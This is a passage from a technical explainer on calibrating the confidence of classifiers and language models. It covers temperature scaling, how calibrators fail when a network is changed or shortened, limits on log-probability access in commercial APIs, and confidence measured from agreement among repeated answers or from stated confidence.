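Suppose a two-class network is overconfident and needs a temperature of 1.5. Its owner replaces it with a network that is right 82% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The old temperature turns odds of 4 to 1 into $4^{1/1.5}$, or about 2.5 to 1, which lowers the confidence from 80% to 72%. The error grows from 2 percentage points to 10. Histogram binning would cause the same error, even though it uses neither logits nor logarithms. If the old network was right 72% of the time when its confidence was near 80%, the fitted table would replace the new network's 80% confidence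 with 72%.

A "model-agnostic" method can run on different networks, but parameters fitted to one network may not be valid for another. Refitting usually takes little effort because the labels in the calibration set don't depend on the network. The user can run the same examples through the new network and fit again, as long as the new network didn't train on them.

### How miscalibration differs between networks

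The damage from an old calibrator depends on how much the two networks' errors differ. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested the calibration of 180 image networks from 16 families, each with its own basic design. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, then new, were among the most accurate and best calibrated networks, although many researchers had expected larger and more accurate networks to be more overconfident after the results of Guo and colleagues in 2017. Most networks were slightly overconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but one family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was strongly underconfident.

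The amount of training data did not explain the differences. For one ResNet, Minderer and colleagues raised the number of pretraining images from 1.3 million to 300 million, and the ECE after temperature scaling stayed between 1.82% and 1.85%. They concluded that the network's design matters more.

In 2025, Hekler and colleagues found that three older networks (ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and a Swin transformer) were overconfident on ImageNet, while the newer ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA were underconfident. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of ViT-B/16 from 3.8% to 2.1% by reducing its confidence, but it improved ConvNeXt's calibration by raising its confidence. Swapping the two networks' temperatures would therefore leave both worse calibrated than if they had not been corrected.

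The newer networks' calibration also improved on ImageNet-V2, a later collection of similar photographs. Their ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points, while the older networks' ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points. Hekler and colleagues call this robustness. Minderer and colleagues had seen the same pattern in NoisyStudent, but argued that the network was underconfident to begin with. Unfamiliar pictures push networks toward overconfidence, which happened to cancel the underconfidence. NoisyStudent's apparent advantage disappeared after temperature scaling. EVA fits this explanation, because calibrators fitted on ordinary pictures raised its ECE on ImageNet-V2. But the newer networks still had a lower ECE than the older ones after correction, even on very unusual pictures, so cancellation is probably not the whole explanation.

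Networks of the same design can also be miscalibrated in opposite directions. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reports that its ResNet-50 was highly underconfident and its ViT-B/16 slightly underconfident, whereas Hekler and colleagues had found both designs overconfident. The two studies used different published weights. The table gives the 2024 results on ImageNet as percentages, averaged over each family.

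| Family | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 15.26 | 2.65 |
| EfficientNet | 15.72 | 3.48 |
| ConvNeXt | 16.46 | 3.67 |
| Vision transformer | 4.40 | 4.09 |
| Swin transformer | 5.85 | 3.63 |
| CLIP | 1.96 | 1.89 |

These averages hide large differences within families. The uncorrected ECE was 2.7% for ResNet-18, 3.6% for ResNet-34, 41.2% for ResNet-50 and 13.6% for ResNet-101, but the ResNet-50 in the SMART experiments had an ECE of only 3.7%. Using different pretrained weights for the same architecture can therefore change calibration more than changing the architecture.

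The best calibrator in the 2024 comparison was a version of histogram binning that fits one lookup table for all classes, using each image's top-class confidence. It lowered the average ECE of every family in the results table to between 0.4% and 0.8%. But a lookup table that corrects a 41-point error on one ResNet-50 would badly miscalibrate another whose confidence was nearly right.

Fine-tuning changes calibration too. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of the designs on medical images, such as breast ultrasound and chest X-rays. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were then better calibrated than ViT and BEiT, regardless of how old the design was. On altered skin images, the ECE of all four rose along with their classification errors. The newer networks' unusual behaviour on ImageNet therefore probably came from their training rather than their design.

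### Deleting layers from one network

Shrinking a network can also invalidate its calibrator. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) did this to Laya, a network with 421 million parameters that takes a text, a question and several named options, and outputs a probability for each option. Laya has 28 layers, followed by a small component that computes one logit per option. They deleted the last layers before this component and did not retrain the rest.

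They then fitted a temperature for each shortened network in two ways. One used labelled examples, and the other used no labels but chose the temperature that minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the shortened network's probabilities and the full network's on the same texts. They tested both on nine sets of synthetic questions, 1,494 in total, fitting the temperature for each set on the other eight. The temperatures in the table are averages from the labelled fits.

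| Layers deleted | Decisions changed | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after, with labels | ECE after, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 1.21 | 4.8% | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.83 | 6.2% | 5.6% | 4.3% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 0.24 | 39.2% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 8 | 2.4% | 0.09 | 55.5% | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 0.03 | 59.6% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 12 | 40.6% | 0.02 | 34.8% | 28.4% | 28.4% |

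The full network had an ECE of 5.9%. Deleting six layers left more than 99% of its decisions unchanged but made its probabilities badly miscalibrated. With seven layers deleted, accuracy was still 87%, but average confidence had fallen from 92% to 35%. A single temperature corrected nearly all of this miscalibration until the decisions also began to fail. With 12 layers deleted, accuracy was only 58%, and the temperature helped little.

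The fitted temperatures are not interchangeable. In a two-option question, the temperature of 0.24 fitted to the version with six deleted layers raises a confidence of 0.60 to 0.84. The same temperature would raise a confidence of 0.80 to 0.997 in the version with two deleted layers, which needs a temperature of 1.21 to lower its confidence. A lookup table fitted by isotonic regression has the same problem. The table for the version with seven deleted layers lowered its ECE from 52.0% to 0.9% by turning confidences that averaged 35% into probabilities that averaged about 87%.

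Temperatures fitted with labels also failed on one of the nine sets, which contained 273 questions about HR with 12 options that Laya had never seen in training. With six layers deleted, the ECE on this set was 14.8% after the labelled fit and 7.1% after the label-free one, compared with 7.5% for the full network. This may be because the labelled fit corrects the full network's overconfidence on the other eight sets, where its confidence averaged 94% and its accuracy 88%. On the HR questions, the full network's average confidence and accuracy were both 84%, so the same correction would leave the shortened network underconfident.

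Copying the full network's confidence can also copy its miscalibration. On 800 questions from public benchmarks, the full network was right 37% of the time with an average confidence of 57%, and its ECE was 20.0%. The version with six layers deleted had an ECE of 7.5%, because its low confidence happened to suit the difficult questions. The temperature fitted with labels raised this to 9.0%, and the one fitted without labels raised it to 11.3%.

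Rounding the weights harmed calibration much less than deleting layers did. Rounding most weights to four bits changed 5.5% of decisions, far more than deleting six layers did, but moved the ECE by only 0.4 percentage points. Counting changed decisions is therefore a poor way to check whether an old calibrator still works.

Retraining the shortened network did not remove the need for a new temperature either. Khan and Tiwari deleted 12 layers and trained the remaining ones to imitate the full network's probabilities. Accuracy on the eight familiar sets rose from 55% to 87%, but the ECE over all nine sets was still 31.9%. A temperature fitted without labels lowered it to 1.9%.

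A single network can need different temperatures at different depths. Khan and Tiwari let Laya answer after 20 layers if its confidence was high enough, and otherwise ran all 28. On the familiar sets, keeping changed decisions below 1% took an average of 23.0 layers with the uncorrected confidence and 20.4 with a temperature fitted for that exit. Deleting six layers, which left 22, changed a similar share of decisions, so stopping early used less computation than deleting layers only after calibration.

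These results come from one network, and language models wrote both the questions and the labels. The number of layers that an owner can safely delete varies between networks. Across all the questions, including the public ones, deleting six layers changed 4% of Laya's decisions but 21% of the decisions made by a similar model built on a different 22-layer network.

### Design choices that shape the logits

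Designers' choices also affect the size or offset of a network's logits. Label smoothing, for example, moves some probability in the training labels from the true class to all classes equally. If it moves 0.1 of the probability and there are 1,000 classes, the target is 0.9001 for the true class and 0.0001 for each of the others. The log loss is then lowest when the true class's logit is $\log(0.9001/0.0001) = 9.1$ above the rest. Without smoothing, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, which encourages larger logits.

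In Minderer and colleagues' main comparison, only the NoisyStudent family used label smoothing, which may explain its underconfidence. To test the effect, they trained copies of one EfficientNet with different amounts of smoothing. Before correction, the smoothed copies had the lowest ECE, because smoothing had acted like an unfitted temperature. After temperature scaling, the copy without smoothing was best calibrated at every level of image corruption.

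A normalised output layer limits the logits more directly. It scales the vectors that represent the input and each class to length 1. The similarity between the input and a class then lies between −1 and 1, and the network multiplies it by a scale $s$ to get the logit. Without this multiplication, no class out of 1,000 could have a probability above about 0.7%. Doubling $s$ has the same effect as halving the temperature, so two networks with the same similarities but different scales need different temperatures.

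Designers can also cap the logits, for instance by replacing each $z$ with $30\tanh(z/30)$, which lies between −30 and 30. The cap hardly affects small logits but compresses the gaps between large ones. The gap between logits of 4 and 2 shrinks from 2 to 1.98, so the confidence of a two-class network stays at 0.88. The gap between 40 and 38 shrinks to about 0.5, and the confidence falls to 0.63. A calibrator fitted on the capped logits would give wrong confidences if a later version of the software supplied the uncapped ones.

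Label smoothing, the scale of a normalised layer and the cap all affect the gaps between logits, so they affect the probabilities. A calibrator that uses only probabilities therefore has to be refitted when any of them changes, just like one that uses raw logits.

A penalty on the log-sum-exp is different, because it acts on the offset. It adds a term to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{log loss} + \lambda \Bigl(\log \sum_j e^{z_j}\Bigr)^2$$

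The penalty can fall to zero without any probability changing. For example, it is lower for the logits (−0.14, −2.14, −4.14) than for (4, 2, 0), although both give the probabilities (0.867, 0.117, 0.016). This shift doesn't affect a calibrator that uses only probabilities, or a shift-invariant calibrator that uses raw logits.

This would affect energy-based calibration, because it sets each temperature from the log-sum-exp. In the earlier example, the two normal curves were centred on energies of −12 and −7. If the penalty kept every energy close to zero, both curves would be almost zero for every input, and every prediction would get the same temperature of 1.5. Refitting the curves would help only if the energy still varied enough to separate right answers from wrong ones.

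## Language models that hide their logits

All the calibrators described so far take at least one probability for every class. Companies that sell access to language models often return less, and some of the strongest models return only text. Temperature scaling can work with a partial list of probabilities, but only for some questions. Without any probabilities, the user needs another measure of confidence.

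### Why a token's probability is not the chance of being right

A language model writes text one token at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. These tokens are the classes, so each class is a possible continuation of the text rather than an answer to the user's question.

A model asked for the capital of Australia might give the first token "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 and "The" a probability of 0.3, because it could also write "The capital is Canberra". The probability of "Canberra" as the first token then understates how often the model gives that answer. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens doesn't solve this, because the product is the probability of one exact wording. Three tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of 0.51, and a longer wording of the same answer usually has a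 lower one.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the log-probability of the final answer can overstate how consistently they reach it. Suppose such a model concludes "A" in six out of ten attempts at a question and "B" in the other four. By the time it writes the final letter, it is mostly copying its conclusion, so the letter may have a probability of 0.99 in every attempt, even though the model chooses A only 60% of the time. Labelled questions are still needed to measure how often such answers are right, because the 60% only measures how often the model chooses A.

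Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that language models are often reasonably calibrated after their initial training on text, but frequently become overconfident after preference alignment, which trains them to give the responses people prefer.

### What the providers expose

Someone who downloads a model's weights can read every logit and hidden layer. For example, *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose et al., 2026) compares the next-token probabilities of 12 downloadable models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, with target distributions. The paper uses "calibration" in a different sense, testing whether a model asked for a random number from a given distribution produces each number with the right frequency. A model could do this well and still be overconfident about its answers to factual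 questions.

OpenAI's services return much less than the full logits. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its APIs, a developer can request the log-probability of each token in the response and of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. The limit was five in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023). Even a complete list of log-probabilities would leave out the constant offset between them and the logits.

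Newer models restrict access to log-probabilities further. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the log-probability settings from their requests unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so they never return log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* confirms this for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, but a developer who gets log-probabilities this way learns little about the model's confidence when it reasons.

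Neither document gives a reason for the restriction. It may be partly because the final token's probability means little after a long chain of reasoning, but that wouldn't explain why a company would withhold it. Users on OpenAI's forum have guessed at other reasons, for example in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*.

Even a documented feature may not work. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user reported that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's log-probability but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but an error from its smaller version. A separate report, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, says that GPT-5.1 returned no log-probabilities when the developer enforced a fixed output format. This is inconvenient for calibration because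 a fixed format is an easy way to make a model answer with a single letter.

Google added log-probabilities for its Gemini models to Vertex AI, its cloud service, in July 2025. Developers can see the scores of the chosen token and its top alternatives (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). Google Cloud's reference page includes settings for both, and the documentation for the LangChain software library gives a range of 1 to 20 alternatives. Access has been unreliable here too. One developer found that a newer Google interface lacked the settings (*Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*). Another complained that the feature had repeatedly appeared and disappeared over almost a year (*Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*).

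Users of Anthropic's Claude get only its text. *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists Claude, GPT and Gemini among the models whose programming interface gives access only to input and output. This understated the access to GPT, since OpenAI had documented log-probabilities a year earlier. The survey is also two years old, so anyone planning an evaluation should check Anthropic's current documentation.

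### Temperature scaling from a short list

A list of 20 log-probabilities is enough to calibrate a model's answers to many multiple-choice questions. Suppose the model gives the options A to D the probabilities 0.60, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02, and spreads the remaining 0.13 over tokens that aren't options. Dividing the four options' probabilities by their sum, 0.87, gives (0.69, 0.23, 0.06, 0.02). A temperature of 2 turns these into (0.49, 0.28, 0.14, 0.09).

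Someone with the four raw logits would get exactly the same result, however much probability the other tokens have, because temperature scaling depends only on the differences between the options' logits. Jin and colleagues use the same definition with the raw logits, applying the softmax only to those of the four option letters.

The user still has to decide what counts as an option. Many vocabularies contain one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space before it. If each has a probability of 0.3, adding the probabilities before applying a temperature of 2 gives option A a weight of $\sqrt{0.6} = 0.77$, while adding after applying it gives $2\sqrt{0.3} = 1.10$. Either choice can work, as long as the user makes the same one when fitting and applying the temperature.

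An option missing from the list causes only a small error in the confidence if the list is long enough. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.03, D is missing, and the smallest probability on the list is 0.0001. D's probability is then at most 0.0001, and at a temperature of 2, the confidence in A is between 0.700 and 0.705. But if D is the right answer, the log loss is at least 4.9 and could be far higher, so a few such questions could change the fitted temperature considerably.

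Scaling the whole vocabulary is much harder. Suppose a service returns only the chosen token's probability, 0.99. The other 0.01 may belong to a single token or be spread over 100,000. At a temperature of 2, a single token would have a weight of $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$. If the 0.01 is spread evenly, each token has a probability of $10^{-7}$, and their combined weight is

$$100{,}000 \times \sqrt{10^{-7}} \approx 32,$$

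compared with about 1 for the chosen token. The table gives the chosen token's corrected probability in both cases.

| Temperature | The other 1% on one token | The other 1% spread over 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9999 | 1.0000 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1.25 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.03 |

Temperatures below 1 shrink the unlisted tokens' total share of the probability, so the way it is distributed among them hardly matters. It matters more for overconfident models, which need temperatures above 1, because these enlarge that share. A list of 20 alternatives helps only a little. If the unlisted tokens have a total probability of 0.01 and the smallest listed probability is 0.0001, at least 100 tokens must share the 0.01. At a temperature of 2, their combined weight before normalization is then between 1 and 32, assuming a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

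One could treat all unlisted tokens as a single class called "other" and scale the resulting 21 classes. This gives valid probabilities, but they differ from those the full vocabulary would give. Most users would find it simpler to calibrate only the probability that the answer is correct.

### Confidence from text alone

If a service returns no probabilities, the user can ask the model to state its confidence. Xie and colleagues describe an early version of this method by Stephanie Lin and others, who added "Confidence (0-1):" to the end of the prompt. When asked for a number from 0 to 100, models often gave values that were too high. Chen and Mueller instead asked the model multiple-choice questions about its own answer and averaged the results.

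Platt scaling, also called logistic calibration, can take any confidence between 0 and 1, including one that a language model states in text, so it doesn't need access to the model's internals. Xie and colleagues think it does, and therefore consider it unsuitable for models that return only text. If a model states 90% for 200 answers and 140 of them are right, a calibrator can learn to replace 90% with 70%. The main technical difficulty is a stated confidence of 100%, whose log-odds are infinite. The user has to choose a limit for the confidence, as with the zero probabilities of a random forest, and this choice can strongly affect the fit.

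A second approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. For open-ended questions, the user first groups answers with the same meaning, so that "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" count as one answer. The confidence is the share of responses in the largest group. Some researchers also reword the question between attempts. Xie and colleagues report that Wightman and others got better calibration by using more prompts.

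When a model answers immediately with a single letter and the user samples at a temperature of 1, agreement is a noisy estimate of the probability the log-probabilities would give. If the model chooses A 60% of the time, the share of A has a standard error of about 15 percentage points among ten answers and about 5 points among 100. For a reasoning model, agreement can be more informative than the final token's probability, because each attempt includes a new chain of reasoning. In the earlier example, agreement would be about 60%, where the log-probabilities gave 99%. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom sampling temperature, so its users can't adjust how varied the attempts are.

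Agreement fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. In an extreme case, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Vicuna-7B with label smoothing on one set of questions and found a calibration error of 100% on another. An error that large is possible only if the answers to each question always agreed and were always wrong.

The third option is a separate model that estimates whether an answer is right, such as Hayes and colleagues' Pinocchio. Xie and colleagues report that simply running an open model such as LLaMA on the closed model's answers and reading off the open model's token probabilities works poorly, because the two models generate text differently. Ulmer and others trained an open model on the closed model's answers and whether they were correct. This requires labelled answers, and the training may have to be repeated when the provider changes its model.

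Xie and colleagues call the confidence estimated from repeated answers and self-assessment "near-well-calibrated" and conclude that it needs less correction. That seems too optimistic, since they also report that the confidences models state are often too high. It is safer to treat any text-based confidence as an uncorrected score and fit a calibrator to it.

### Agreement compared with logits

Jin and colleagues tested both logit-based confidence and agreement among repeated answers on the same four preference-aligned models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, which allows a rough comparison of the two methods. For multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks, they computed confidence from the logits of the option letters. For TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, they measured agreement among repeated answers. The table shows the calibration error of the uncorrected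 models.

| Model | Logits, multiple choice | Agreement, open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu | 17.8% | 5.1% |
| Vicuna | 5.8% | 14.2% |
| OLMo 2 | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Mistral | 33.5% | 7.4% |

The error was lower with agreement than with logits for three of the four models, and averaged 8.5% compared with 17.1%. This suggests that text-only confidence can be usable without correction. But the two columns also use different questions, so the comparison does not show that agreement is the better signal. A model might be well calibrated on trivia and badly calibrated on medical exam questions with either measure.

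A controlled comparison would apply both measures to the same answers and fit the same kind of calibrator to each. Without calibration, it would mostly show which measure happens to be on the right scale. For example, fitting a single temperature on similar questions reduced Mistral's 33.5% to 5.6%.

### A different temperature for each task

People use one language model for many tasks, and a temperature fitted on one task may be wrong for another, just as a temperature fitted to one network may be wrong for a different network.

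Jin and colleagues tested this by calibrating the four models on two kinds of data. In the in-domain test, the calibration questions came from the same multiple-choice collection as the test questions. In the out-of-domain test, the calibration data came from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses. The table gives the ECE on the multiple-choice questions, in per cent. CALM is the training method they propose as a remedy.

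| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature, in-domain | Temperature, out-of-domain | CALM, in-domain | CALM, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu | 17.8 | 2.2 | 25.1 | 17.5 | 10.5 |
| Vicuna | 5.8 | 2.9 | 9.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| OLMo 2 | 11.2 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| Mistral | 33.5 | 5.6 | 27.4 | 25.3 | 8.2 |

A single temperature fitted on matching questions worked well on all four models, but one fitted on Alpaca made two of them worse than no correction. Only OLMo 2 had almost the same error with either temperature, so a general temperature may work better for some models than for others.

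CALM changes the model's weights instead of correcting its output afterwards. Like vector scaling, it gives every class, here every token in the vocabulary, its own multiplier and shift, but it makes them part of the training loss. The training has two levels. The lower level adjusts the weights to minimise the log loss on the training examples, given the current multipliers and shifts. The upper level chooses the multipliers and shifts that give the highest average entropy, meaning less confident predictions, on a separate set of inputs, which need no labels. The lower level is meant to stop the model from becoming uncertain about everything, because the weights still have to predict the training data well.

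Solving this exactly would require second derivatives of the loss with respect to billions of weights. Jin and colleagues avoid them by first taking a few ordinary training steps to estimate how much further the training loss could fall. They then update the weights, multipliers and shifts together in the direction that raises entropy, correcting that direction whenever it would not reduce the remaining training loss enough.

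In the out-of-domain test, CALM had the lowest ECE on three of the four models, but it sometimes reduced accuracy, which temperature scaling leaves unchanged. Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, and the Llama model's average score on five general benchmarks fell by 5.8 percentage points. These two models also varied the most between training runs, so their improvements are less certain than they appear in the table.

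In the in-domain test, CALM was worse than temperature scaling on every model, and on Llama and Mistral it did worse with matching training data than with Alpaca. These results are harder to explain, but fine-tuning on multiple-choice answers may have made the models more confident again. Three other training methods, one of which also used the entropy objective, left Mistral with an ECE of 24% to 31% in that test.

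The entropy objective also relies on the model being overconfident. It always favours less confident predictions and uses no labels that could show when they have become underconfident. Jin and colleagues still needed labels, however, to choose each method's settings by its ECE.

CALM improved agreement-based confidence too. Training on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and other entities, reduced the average calibration error on TriviaQA from 8.5% to 6.7%, although the error rose very slightly on OLMo 2. CALM did not compare this with changing the sampling temperature, which also affects how often answers agree and requires no training.

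For now, temperature scaling is the better choice for anyone who has labelled questions from their task. CALM is more useful for a developer who can't predict what users will ask. CALM needs the model's weights, so people outside the company that owns a closed model can't apply it.

### Comparing open and closed models

An outside evaluator comparing an open model with GPT-6 Astra can't use log-probabilities for both. If the evaluator computed confidence from logits for the open model and from repeated answers for GPT-6 Astra, a difference in the results could come from the models or from the measures. A fair comparison therefore has to use measures that need only the models' text, and ignore the open model's logits.

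Agreement costs more to measure than stated confidence. OpenAI listed GPT-6.1 Sol, which returns no log-probabilities, at $10 per million output tokens when it was released in September 2026. If each answer takes 1,000 tokens, including the reasoning, asking 2,000 questions once costs about $20. Asking each question 20 times to measure agreement costs about $400. Stated confidence adds only a few tokens to each answer, so it would cost little more than $20.

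Where a provider allows it, switching off reasoning to get log-probabilities is even cheaper. GPT-6.1 Terra and an open model could then both answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and temperature scaling over the options would be exact for both. But Terra reasons by default, so the comparison would apply to a mode that many of its users never see. A temperature fitted in that mode might not suit the model when it reasons.

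The evaluator must also decide whether to correct the confidences before comparing them. Uncorrected values show how far a user could trust the confidence as it is, while corrected values show more about how well each model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For the corrected comparison, each model should get the same number of labelled questions from the same task, because the choice of calibration questions often mattered more than the choice of method in the experiments of Jin and colleagues. The Brier score for whether each answer is right works with any confidence between 0 and 1, including 100% when all repeated answers agree.

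Another advantage of open models is that the evaluator can keep the weights. A provider can replace the model behind a name. For example, OpenAI's `chat-latest` always refers to the newest model in ChatGPT, and the company updated it on October 7, 2026. After that update, a calibrator fitted to `chat-latest` in September would have been correcting a different model. An evaluator therefore needs to request a fixed version where one exists, or keep the labelled questions and refit the calibrator.
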